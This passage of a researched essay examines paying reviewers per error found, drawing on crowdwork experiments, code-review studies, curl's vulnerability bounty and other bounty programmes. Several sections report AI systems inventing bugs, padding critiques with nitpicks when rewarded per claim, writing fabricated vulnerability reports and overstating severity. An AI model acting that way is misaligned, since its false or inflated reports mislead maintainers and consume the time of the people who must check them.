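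### Errors that people can't recognise

Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of slips in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were on the screen.

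People did even worse on one correct figure. To see that it was correct, they had to know about two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of answers accepted the figure, and the rest were false alarms. Paying more for each error found would hardly have reduced them.

By a rough calculation, leaving out the two tables that required special knowledge raises d′ from 0.9 to about 2.1. This assumes that the four wrong figures were one slip in the digits, one wrong year, one wrong category and one error that required the rules to spot. With all the tables included, the hit rate is then about 67% and the false alarm rate, inferred from the overall accuracy, is about 33%. Without those two tables, the rates are about 79% and 10%. No bonus in these experiments had an effect close to that size.

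Giving people the missing knowledge worked much better. In the entrance experiment, some people were told only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Others had specific rules, such as that a doorstep of up to two centimetres is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. The rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6%, more than five times the gain from the bonus, and added only about 0.4 seconds per photograph. Part of that gain arose because the researchers had used the same rules to decide which labels were correct. But a payer looking for a particular kind of error is in the same situation, since reviewers can't report it reliably if they don't know what the payer counts as an error.

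Practice may also improve accuracy. After the first experiments, Jain and colleagues tested unaided raters from the same pool again. Accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%, without any bonus. The raters had done more fact-checking in the meantime, for this project and others, although some of the rise could be due to a different mix of people taking part.

In the emissions experiment, differences between reviewers also mattered more than the prize. About a week before the task, some participants had filled in a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. This was a correlation, so making people more suspicious wouldn't necessarily make them better reviewers.

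In the 2024 OpenAI study, McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors reviewing code caught fewer bugs than the models. The most important, they thought, was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the relevant Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. Pay per error might have helped with the first problem, if the contractors had stopped while there were still bugs they could recognise, but probably not much with the other two.

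### Three ways to pay code reviewers

*A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy et al., 2025) compared pay schemes for people reviewing code. The 67 participants, recruited at a German university, read a short Java program for sorting and searching a list and ticked the lines they thought were wrong. The researchers had put three bugs into the program. Participants knew that it didn't work as intended, but not how many bugs it had. They could submit their answers whenever they liked.

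The first group received a fixed fee. The second received a fixed amount plus a large prize for finding all three bugs, minus a charge for each minute spent and each line marked. The researchers designed this scheme to imitate unpaid open-source work, in which developers mainly want to make the program work but give up time they could use for something else. The third group received €25 plus €2.50 times the average number of bugs found by the other people in the session. In a survey, developers had asked for this kind of team bonus.

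The main measure was the F1 score, which combines hits, false alarms and misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Someone who finds one of the three bugs and marks two correct lines as bugs has one hit, two false alarms and two misses, which gives a score of 2/6, or 0.33 out of a possible 1.

| Pay | People | Average F1 | Average time |
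|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 22 | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s |
| Prize for all bugs, with charges for time and marked lines | 22 | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s |
| Fixed amount plus team bonus | 23 | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s |

The researchers had predicted that people with a financial incentive would do better than people with a fixed fee, but they did worse. None of the differences in F1 was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference between two groups unless it exceeded 1.16 standard deviations, a very large effect. By the usual formulas, a reliable test for a difference of half a standard deviation would need nearly 90 people per group. In the editor's assessment of the study, *Bug detection in software engineering*, Chambers (2024) concludes that the main lesson is that much larger samples are needed.

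None of these schemes simply paid reviewers for each error they found. In the second group, someone who found two bugs earned nothing for them and was charged for every line marked. In the third group, pay depended on what others found, so people earned nothing for the bugs they found themselves. We can therefore learn little from the low scores about what would happen if each reviewer were paid for each bug.

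The times are more informative. People competing for the all-bugs prize finished about eight minutes sooner than people with the team bonus, a significant difference. Leaving early made sense for anyone who doubted they could find all three bugs, because it saved them money. In a pilot, three people each looked for the three bugs in this program and together made four of a possible nine finds. If each bug has a 44% chance of being found, and the chances are independent, only about 9% of people will find all three. The prize group also found few bugs. This supports the earlier concern about prizes for finding everything.

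It's harder to explain why the group with the team bonus took longest, since their own work earned them nothing extra. Bershadskyy et al. suggest social pressure, noting that these participants also reported somewhat more worry and distress. Across all three groups, people who took longer tended to have higher scores, but the slowest group had the lowest average. With so few people, either pattern could be misleading.

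F1 is also a poor measure for separating skill from readiness to report. If the code has three bugs, a reviewer who marks one of them and nothing else scores 0.5, and so does a reviewer who marks all three along with six sound lines. The two have very different criteria for reporting an error, and a payer might strongly prefer one to the other.

Such a bounty might be popular with developers. Of the 30 people in the survey, 12 wanted part of their pay to depend on the quality of their own work, for instance on each bug correctly identified. None of them currently had such a bonus. Nobody wanted a penalty for low-quality work, so it may be hard to recruit reviewers for a scheme that charges for mistakes.

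### Nitpicks and invented bugs

None of these experiments shows whether a bounty leads to more nitpicks, because the tasks had no category for minor flaws. An emissions figure is right or wrong, and a line of Java counts as correct unless it contains one of the three planted bugs. In ordinary code review, a reviewer can nearly always find a variable name to criticize.

McAleese and colleagues' contractors wrote far fewer nitpicks and invented far fewer bugs than the AI critics did. The critics were an early system based on GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. But the study comes close to testing a per-error bounty, with an AI as the reviewer.

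To produce a critique, the system generated 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted human rating} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A model trained on contractors' judgments of earlier critiques predicted the rating. The second term adds a fixed credit, k, for each passage the critique criticises, whether or not the criticism is right. So k works like a bounty, much like the money Mao and colleagues' workers earned for every box.

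McAleese and colleagues tried four values of k, which led to critiques of about two, three, four and five passages on average. As k rose, more critiques covered all the serious problems, but more also contained nitpicks or invented bugs. The system reported problems more readily but was no better at judging code, as theory predicts for a reviewer whose ability is fixed. The score's first term limited this increase in nitpicks and false claims, because contractors had marked down critiques that contained them. Without that term, the critique with the most complaints would always have scored highest.

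Training, by contrast, improved the trade-off between detection and false alarms. On bugs that people had already noticed in ordinary use, the trained critic caught more and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training but hadn't learned specifically from critiques. A human reviewer might make a similar gain by learning the relevant libraries.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the rest, the reported problems were less serious or not real. When second contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only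 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, but the critic evidently drew attention to faults that people had missed.

Contractors working with the critic balanced thoroughness against false claims better than either did alone. They started from its draft and often deleted some of its comments, but seldom added new ones. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. For the same number of spurious claims, they covered more of the serious problems than the critic did at any setting of k. A per-error bounty could undermine this arrangement, because a reviewer paid for each accepted comment loses income by deleting a nitpick that the adjudicator might have accepted.

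## What happened in programmes that pay for errors

The crowdwork experiments mostly recruited people first and then assigned them to a pay scheme. Anyone can send a report to a public bounty programme, so the money can also change who takes part. These programmes keep records of what people reported and what the organisation accepted, sometimes over many years.

### The decline of curl's bounty

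curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. From April 2019 to January 2026, the project paid for reports of security vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker could exploit. Reports came in through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and curl's own security team decided which were real. Reporters earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

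The programme worked well at first. By the start of 2024 the team had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the other two-thirds described neither. The money had always attracted some people Stenberg calls "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. But the team could usually recognise and discard their reports quickly.

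For years the team had confirmed more than 15% of the reports. The programme began to decline in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5% while the number of reports more than doubled. In the time it had once taken to receive 100 reports, about 15 of them real vulnerabilities, the team now received a little over 200, about ten of them real.

### Checking reports and arguing about severity

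Checking a bad report takes much longer than sending one. In December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the fault. He asked for details, got a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

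Two years later, such reports took up much of his week. Twelve arrived on HackerOne in one week and none was real, as Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. In the following week's email, he counted nine more, with one confirmed vulnerability among them, and one report was 736 lines long.

Reports of real faults can also take a long time to settle, because the team has to decide whether a fault is a vulnerability or just a bug. In 2022 someone reported that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection mid-message. Stenberg called it a "terribly annoying bug" but not a vulnerability, since it would seriously affect only applications that already allowed a transfer to run forever. The reporter disagreed, and stood to gain money and prestige if the team classed it as a vulnerability.

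The curl team grades vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, but these grades are rough. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the team doesn't know how people use curl, so an affected user might reasonably rate the same fault differently. Reporters therefore have plenty of room to argue about the grade. When he ended the bounty, Stenberg complained about people who tried hard to present their finding as critical but wouldn't help to fix it. He later wrote that it was "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem.

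Bounties give people a reason to exaggerate, but unpaid reports can be exaggerated too. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, for which curl paid nothing. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. The last proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was good at finding faults but labelled far too many of them as vulnerabilities.

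### Why the share of real reports fell

Regular reporters may have lowered their standards, worse reporters may have joined, or language models may have made reports so easy to write that people sent in anything. The curl records don't track individual reporters over time, so they offer only clues about how much each of these contributed.

Wrong reports more than doubled, while reports of real vulnerabilities, if anything, fell. If the same people had become more willing to report, both numbers would have risen. Most of the extra reports must therefore have come from people or tools that could hardly tell a vulnerability from sound code.

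Newcomers are a likely source. According to Stenberg, most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported to it before. Such a programme can get much worse within a year even if its experienced reporters work as they always have.

Language models probably lowered everyone's threshold for submitting a report by reducing the work of writing one. Suppose someone whose time is worth $25 an hour needs eight hours to write up a suspected vulnerability. If the average reward is $1,150, the report is worth writing only if it has at least a 17% chance of acceptance. If a language model writes it in ten minutes, a 0.4% chance is enough, so a reporter who cares only about money should now send in almost anything.

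Stenberg also noticed that even reports that didn't look machine-written had declined in quality, and suspected that AI had misled those reporters too. Someone who believes in a vulnerability that a model invented has lost sensitivity rather than adopted a looser criterion, because the evidence they rely on no longer separates faulty code from sound code.

Bounties and the ease of writing reports with language models cannot fully explain the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, which are widely used tools for building software. Over the four quarters in which curl's reports rose sharply, reports to the others stayed flat or declined slightly, even though reporters could have used the same language models and earned money there too.

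Something about curl must have attracted the extra reports. Its fame may have played a part, and so may the fact that it is written in C, a language in which memory faults are a familiar kind of vulnerability. Stenberg suspects that the money was a big part of the reason, but says it is still open to speculation why curl suffered more than others. The comparison also covers only the number of reports, so the share of real ones may have fallen elsewhere without outsiders noticing.

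He also suggests that the first five years of the bounty may have used up the easy-to-find vulnerabilities. Precision would then fall even if reporters were as skilful and careful as before. The number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 shows that curl hadn't run out of them, but the remaining ones may have been too hard for the people and tools of 2025 to find.

### Dropping the reward instead of charging a fee

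People suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, which would deter the weakest ones. Stenberg objected that taking payments from many countries is complicated, that refunds and disputes would create more work for the team, and that a fee would put off some people who had found real faults. He thought it simpler to stop paying reporters, though he did not rule out a fee later.

The curl project's existing penalties for bad reports were too weak while a lucky report could earn more than a thousand dollars. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg described a single reduction as "a very small nudge". The team could also ban people, and it threatened to publicly ridicule anyone who submitted careless AI-written reports.

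### What happened after the money stopped

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, when the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. The flow of reports then "dried out substantially", according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl security moves again*, but he couldn't tell whether this was because the rewards had ended or because people hadn't yet found where to send reports. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

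Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions. No reporter had asked about the missing reward, and bad AI-written reports "may have dropped".

Then the number of reports rose far above its level under the bounty. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the curl team was confirming 15–16% of them, more than three times the 2025 share. Together, these increases mean that the team was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities per month as in 2025. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, compared with 87 from the bounty in almost seven years.

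The mix of reports had also changed since the bounty's early years. The shares below come from counts Stenberg made at different times, and the 2026 shares are approximate.

| Reports | Reward | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to the end of 2023 | Yes | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2026, from spring | No | 15–16% | 43% | 41% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | No | 11% | 80% | 9% |

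Precision in 2026 was about the same as in the early years if we count only vulnerabilities as hits, but it rose from 34% to nearly 60% if we count every real fault. Many of the ordinary bugs are close to nitpicks. Stenberg says AI tools often find faults that no user has ever run into, by combining options in ways nobody would try in practice. The share of such reports rose after curl stopped paying, so a bounty isn't needed to produce them.

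AI tools improved enormously at about the same time as curl removed the reward, so the quality of reports may have recovered for that reason rather than because bad reporters stayed away. When someone asked Stenberg what curl had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they were seeing the same trend, and probably few of those projects had ended a bounty that spring.

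We therefore can't tell from the before-and-after comparison how much of the improvement came from dropping the reward. It does show that a project can receive many good reports without paying for them when outsiders have other reasons to search. Finding a vulnerability in curl brings public credit, and AI companies use well-known software to test and demonstrate their models. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in a collaboration with OpenAI and produced a list of 22 issues. The team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability at the time of Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. A company that needs someone to check its internal reports can't expect volunteers like these.

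Good reports also have to be checked. In April a new one arrived every 20 hours on average, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* called them "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is". The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. In October the project began to handle less serious vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people could help, and became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. A lower share of confirmed reports late in 2026 may therefore reflect stricter judging rather than worse reports.

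### Programmes that kept paying

HackerOne's figures suggest that money isn't the main cause of bad reports. If it were, programmes that kept paying should have done much worse than curl in 2026. Submissions across the platform grew by 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, but HackerOne says the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. High and critical vulnerabilities rose from 26–28% of the total to 32%. So the surge in AI-assisted reports didn't lower average quality, even though most of these programmes pay. However, HackerOne published the figures to advertise a service for checking reports, and the average could hide several programmes whose reports got worse, as curl's did in 2025.

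Even if the share of valid reports stays the same, more reports mean more work. For every 100 reports that organisations received a year earlier, including 75 that were not confirmed, they now received 176, including 132 that were not confirmed. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in bounties in the year to June 2026. The number of valid reports still awaiting a fix had risen by 131% in two years, although companies were fixing faults faster. In the accompanying survey, security managers said it took 30 hours on average to validate a critical finding. When the backlog is growing, paying for more reports achieves little unless the organisation also pays people to check them and fix the faults.

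The security company Sophos kept its bounty, with rewards of up to $80,000. Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* says that only a fairly small share of reports have ever been valid and that AI has made this problem much worse. It also warns that results can skew towards less serious faults, and mentions disputes about severity like those at curl.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

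The best evidence on the effect of bounty size comes from Google. In July 2024 its main programme raised the maximum reward for a vulnerability in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using two Google programmes with unchanged rewards as a comparison. The data end in December 2024, before AI tools for reporting bugs became popular.

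| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The monthly number of all vulnerabilities rose by about 37%, but it did not clearly jump at the time of the change. Reports of exceptional quality increased proportionally much more, and the most sensitive products had three more vulnerabilities a month than before. The number for those products also jumped significantly in July itself, which is the strongest sign that the money was responsible. The comparison programmes had no significant changes.

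If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional high- or critical-severity vulnerability cost about $17,000, more than twice the average reward. This is because Google, as in the earlier search model, also paid the higher rewards for vulnerabilities that people would have reported anyway. That cost may still be low for a company whose products have billions of users.

The results fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that people shift their effort towards whatever pays best. Google raised rewards most for the vulnerabilities it most wanted. Established reporters found more of these, while the share in a middle tier fell. A uniform increase would have given reporters less reason to switch.

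The raise also affected who took part. The number of first-time reporters per month didn't change, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive, and most of them hadn't come from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who choose where to work based on pay, from people who come across a bug by chance while using a product. A reward that only experts can realistically win attracts experts. Someone who can't find a serious vulnerability gains nothing from a higher reward for one, unless reports take so little effort to write that guessing is worthwhile.

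However, the study counts only vulnerabilities that Google accepted. Most reports lead to no accepted bug, and the study doesn't report whether false alarms became more common after July 2024. Google's staff also decided which reports were severe or exceptional, so part of the change could come from how they graded. The extra serious finds are still good evidence that money increases detection.

### The flood reaches Google

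Google's bounty for open-source software, one of the two comparison programmes, pays from $100 to $31,337. On 1 October 2026 Google suspended most of the programme until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

Rewards in this programme had stayed at about the same level from 2022 until at least Wang and colleagues' study, so the flood probably came because reports had become easier to produce, not because the bounty had risen. It came months after Stenberg had declared curl's bad reports practically gone, which might suggest that the people sending them had moved to programmes that paid.

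But Google's statement is hard to compare with curl's figures. About 84% of curl's reports in 2026 described no vulnerability, so by a strict standard the vast majority weren't valid either. Invalid reports were also normal at Google. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), Brown and Jaycox say that only about one report in six led to a fix, both in the company's AI bounty and across its programmes generally. Google didn't publish the number of submissions or the share it accepted, so it's unclear whether quality fell or the usual proportion of bad reports became unmanageable at a higher volume.

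Other programmes have changed who can take part or how many reports they accept. In July 2026, GitHub kept its bounty but split it into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, the shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for many years, stopped accepting new reports during the same surge of AI-generated reports, according to SecurityWeek. A private scheme can keep a high reward and avoid much of the flood by inviting only people with a good record, but it then misses errors that unknown newcomers would have found and the regulars did not.

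### Paying for errors in psychology papers

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays people to check published psychology papers. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the review and up to 2,500 more depending on how serious the errors are. Reviewers earn something even if they find no errors, so they have a reason to check papers they expect to be clean. Tying the bonus to severity also discourages nitpicks, provided the people who judge severity can agree. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often couldn't agree on how serious an error was.

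ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree. By late 2024, 17 of 134 had agreed, about 13%. Authors who keep good records and trust their results are probably more willing to let a stranger examine them, and those who suspect a serious mistake have good reason to decline. If so, the papers ERROR checks contain fewer serious errors than psychology papers in general. Its findings will then understate how common such errors are, and its reviewers will earn smaller bonuses than they would on a random sample.

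ERROR also struggled to find reviewers, and the shortage was still being reported in April 2026. This is the opposite of curl's problem, although the rewards are similar. Anyone with a language model can send a report to a public software bounty in minutes, but ERROR needs someone who knows the methods of a particular paper and will work through it properly. If that takes 40 hours, the basic fee comes to at most 25 francs an hour, and the reviewer may also have to criticise a colleague's work openly. Recruiting reviewers for particular papers protects ERROR from a flood of careless reports, but the money doesn't seem enough to attract as many qualified people as it needs.

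### Weibo's payments for corrections

The Chinese social network Weibo lets users attach corrective notes to other people's posts. Weibo's staff decide which notes to display. Since 7 May 2025, an approved note can earn between 5 and 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7), and its author may also receive advertising income from the misleading post. Only the first approved note on each post earns money, and each account can be paid for at most three notes a day.

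These rules limit how much anyone can gain by sending in many notes, and rejected notes earn nothing. But they don't penalise wrong notes, and paying only for the first approved note also rewards speed.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the 90 days before payments began with the 90 days after. Notes were already becoming more common, so the researchers used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without pay.

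| Daily average | Before | After, expected without pay | After, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 22.1 | 37.7 |
| Notes | 17.0 | 32.0 | 76.6 |
| Notes displayed | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

There were about 140% more notes than expected and 71% more people writing them on an average day. Active contributors wrote about 2.0 notes each per day, compared with the 1.4 expected from the trend. Pay increased the number of notes mainly by drawing in more people. The effect on participation was strongest soon after payments began and weakened later in the 90 days.

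Average quality was almost exactly what the trend predicted, although the estimate is imprecise enough that it could have risen or fallen by about a quarter of a point. This is encouraging for anyone worried that paid reviewers will submit junk, but it doesn't show that false alarms stayed level. A language model graded the notes for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and a fluent note with sources can still "correct" an accurate post.

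The number of notes on display did not clearly increase beyond the trend, so the share on display was about 7%, where the trend implied 21%. This lower share doesn't establish that precision fell and Weibo rejected most of the extra notes, because Lin and colleagues could see only which notes were on display when they collected the data. They had no record of which notes Weibo had approved or paid for, and some notes had disappeared because the original post was no longer accessible. Weibo may also have lacked the staff to review so many notes, or have chosen not to display good ones.

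Interviews with 15 contributors suggest that reviewers on Weibo learn little from the adjudicator. One compared submitting a note to "buying a lottery ticket", and others didn't know why Weibo had rejected theirs. People can't improve their judgment or set a sensible criterion if acceptance seems random. Rewards could also influence which posts contributors chose to annotate. One said that checking and annotating someone else's post took at least three to five times as long as writing an ordinary one. Difficult posts can therefore pay badly for the time they take, while obvious mistakes, like nitpicks elsewhere, earn money faster.

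Some users also complained that people used notes to attack opposing groups. A bounty for corrections can attract people who want to harm the author as well as people who want the money, and neither group has much reason to leave a correct post alone.

### The errors that nobody reported

A programme's records show its precision but not its reviewers' sensitivity (d′), because nobody records the errors reviewers missed or the sound work they correctly passed. curl's programme, for example, has no record of someone who reads the code for a week and finds nothing.

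One of the vulnerabilities that curl announced in March 2026 had been in the code for 24.97 years. Everyone who searched for vulnerabilities during the bounty missed it. The programme's figures count only the vulnerabilities that reporters found, so they don't show what share was missed. Fifteen confirmed vulnerabilities in a year could be 15 out of 20 or 15 out of 300.

Later discoveries can at least set an upper limit on the share of errors found. If most of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026 were already in the code when the bounty ended, people had found no more than about half of the vulnerabilities by then, and every further discovery lowers that limit. Frequent duplicate reports can also suggest that few errors remain, because people who search independently will then often find the same ones. But Stenberg attributes the detailed duplicates that curl now receives to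 AI. Reporters who use similar models will find the same errors and overlook the same ones, so frequent duplicates can make code look cleaner than it is.

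## Scoring rules that reward correct claims and charge for wrong ones

By charging for wrong reports, a payer can choose how sure reviewers should be before they report an error. With a bounty B and a charge L, they should report when the probability of an error exceeds L/(B + L), so a payer who wants reports only above a threshold t should set

$$L = B\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a $50 bounty, the charge is $12.50 for a threshold of 20%, $50 for 50% and $200 for 80%. A $10 bounty with a $40 charge also gives a threshold of 80%. Reviewers risk less with these smaller amounts but have less reason to search for long.

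The best threshold, t, depends on the cost of checking a report, C, and the amount the payer saves by fixing a real error, V. A report with probability q of being right is worth checking if qV exceeds C, so t should be C/V. The bounty and the charge drop out of this formula because they cancel on average at the threshold. If a check costs $20 and fixing a real error saves $100, the payer should want any report with at least a 20% chance of being right.

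*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same formula for testing AI models. Most of the benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when the threshold t is 90%, and stating the threshold in the instructions. A payer could also state the threshold for human reviewers, who otherwise tend to adjust their reporting less than the payoffs warrant. An instruction such as "Report anything you think is at least 20% likely to be an error" is easier to follow than a table of charges.

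Developers can also train an AI reviewer with a penalty for wrong claims, but a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one confidence threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt trained models on thresholds stated in the prompt, but their behaviour did not change with the threshold. The paper's method trains models to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold.

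### Why few programmes charge

Charges discourage reviewers from taking part. With a $50 bounty and no charge, someone whose reports are right 85% of the time earns an average of $42.50 per report. A $200 charge for each wrong report cuts that to $12.50, and a single mistake cancels the earnings from four correct reports. An employer can offset this by also paying a fixed fee, which leaves the confidence threshold for reporting unchanged, but a public programme can't, because anyone could sign up just to collect the fee.

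In 2002, Schechter proposed that people who report software faults should pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, wrote that nobody had adopted the idea because it would keep many people from reporting. The maintainers of curl rejected a reporting fee for similar reasons. But the Ethereum Foundation now makes reporters destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before submitting a report, with no refund even if the report is valid.

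A small fee on every report, like the effort of writing one, does little to deter weak reports when rewards are large. With a $20 fee, a report would be worth sending if its chance of being right were above 1% for a $2,000 reward, or above 0.002% for a $1 million reward. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, suggests a deposit of about $100, with generous refunds for honest mistakes. If reporters lost the $100 whenever they were wrong, a report with a 1% chance of being right would be worth sending only for a bounty above $9,900.

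Charges can also discourage reviewers from reporting serious errors they can't confirm. With a $50 bounty and a $50 charge, a reviewer who sees a 10% chance that some code leaks customers' passwords would lose money on average by reporting it. If the leak would cost $100,000 and a check costs $20, the payer would benefit from a report at any probability above 0.02%. Raising the bounty for serious errors to $450 while keeping the charge at $50 would lower the reviewer's break-even probability from 50% to 10%. The payer could also let reviewers submit doubts as questions, with no bounty and no charge.

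### Reputation and caps instead of charges

Many programmes restrict people who submit too many wrong reports. Sherlock, a company that ran contests to find faults in blockchain software, once charged for invalid reports. It replaced the charge with a rule, described in its *Meeting the Payout Criteria*, that withheld payment until a reviewer had at least two valid reports and at least 20% of their reports were valid. Sherlock has since replaced the contests with another service.

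A rule based on a lifetime average has little effect on people with good records. Someone with ten valid reports out of 20 could have sent Sherlock 30 invalid ones before falling below 20%. Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounty programmes, reviews accounts after ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend them for 30 days. Someone who sent one valid report after every nine invalid ones would never trigger that review, though Bugcrowd also demands proof of identity after ten invalid reports.

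A cap on the number of reports gives reviewers a reason to send their best ones first. Apple limited open reports in 2026 after unchecked AI findings flooded its queue, but *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) notes concerns that the limit could also delay credible reports.

Laszka and colleagues compared these rules in a mathematical model. Hackers find possible faults, 20% of which are real, and can spend time checking them before reporting. Without a penalty they check nothing, because checking takes time and earns no extra bounty. The table shows how much each rule, at its best setting, improves the organisation's net benefit. The last column assumes two types of hacker, with half the hackers much worse at checking their finds.

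| Rule | One type of hacker | Two types of hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of valid reports | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The deduction does best when hackers differ in ability, because each hacker can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a minimum share holds everyone to the same standard. The limit on reports is also the easiest to get wrong, since setting it slightly too high or too low loses much of the benefit. The percentages depend on the functions Laszka and colleagues chose, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures. When bounties are low, strict rules of any kind can drive hackers away.

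### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

The formula for the charge assumes that the adjudicator is always right. In practice, reviewers earn money when the adjudicator accepts a report, whether or not it is correct. If the adjudicator accepts a share a of wrong reports and rejects a share e of right ones, a report with probability q of being right has an acceptance probability of a + q(1 − a − e). Reporting pays when this exceeds t = L/(B + L), so the reviewer's actual threshold is

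$$q^* = \frac{t-a}{1-a-e}$$

If the adjudicator accepts 30% of wrong reports and rejects 10% of right ones, the threshold with equal bounty and charge falls from 0.50 to 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. The table shows how these error rates change other thresholds when the bounty is $50.

| Intended threshold | Charge from the simple formula | Actual threshold | Charge that restores the intended threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
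| 20% | $12.50 | 0% | $36 |
| 50% | $50 | 33% | $75 |
| 80% | $200 | 83% | $177 |

In the top row, even a report that the reviewer knows to be wrong earns $6.25 on average, so it pays to report everything. Very high charges discourage reviewers from reporting real errors. The adjudicator rejects one right report in ten, so at a charge of $450 a reviewer who is certain of an error only breaks even on average, and at higher charges any report loses money on average.

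Correcting the charge restores the threshold but not the full incentive to be accurate. With a $50 bounty, a $50 charge and a perfect adjudicator, a correct report earns $100 more than a wrong one. With these error rates, it earns only $60 more on average.

The correction also assumes that the adjudicator's mistakes are random. If the adjudicator regularly accepts one kind of bad argument, reviewers can learn to use it, and no single charge will suit both the reports that use it and those that don't. A second adjudicator helps only if the same arguments don't fool both.

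### When the payer gains by rejecting valid reports

A payer who decides which reports are valid has a reason to reject good ones. The payer can call a valid report wrong, quietly fix the error, keep the bounty and collect the charge. With a $50 bounty, this gains the payer $50 if there is no charge and $250 if the charge is $200. Raising the charge to make the threshold stricter therefore also raises what a dishonest payer can gain. Cohen admits that fraudsters could set up sham programmes to collect deposits and never pay bounties.

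Laszka and colleagues don't model this temptation, but their formula for the organisation's benefit shows a related one. The organisation keeps the deductions, so it makes money on every invalid report if the deduction exceeds the cost of processing it.

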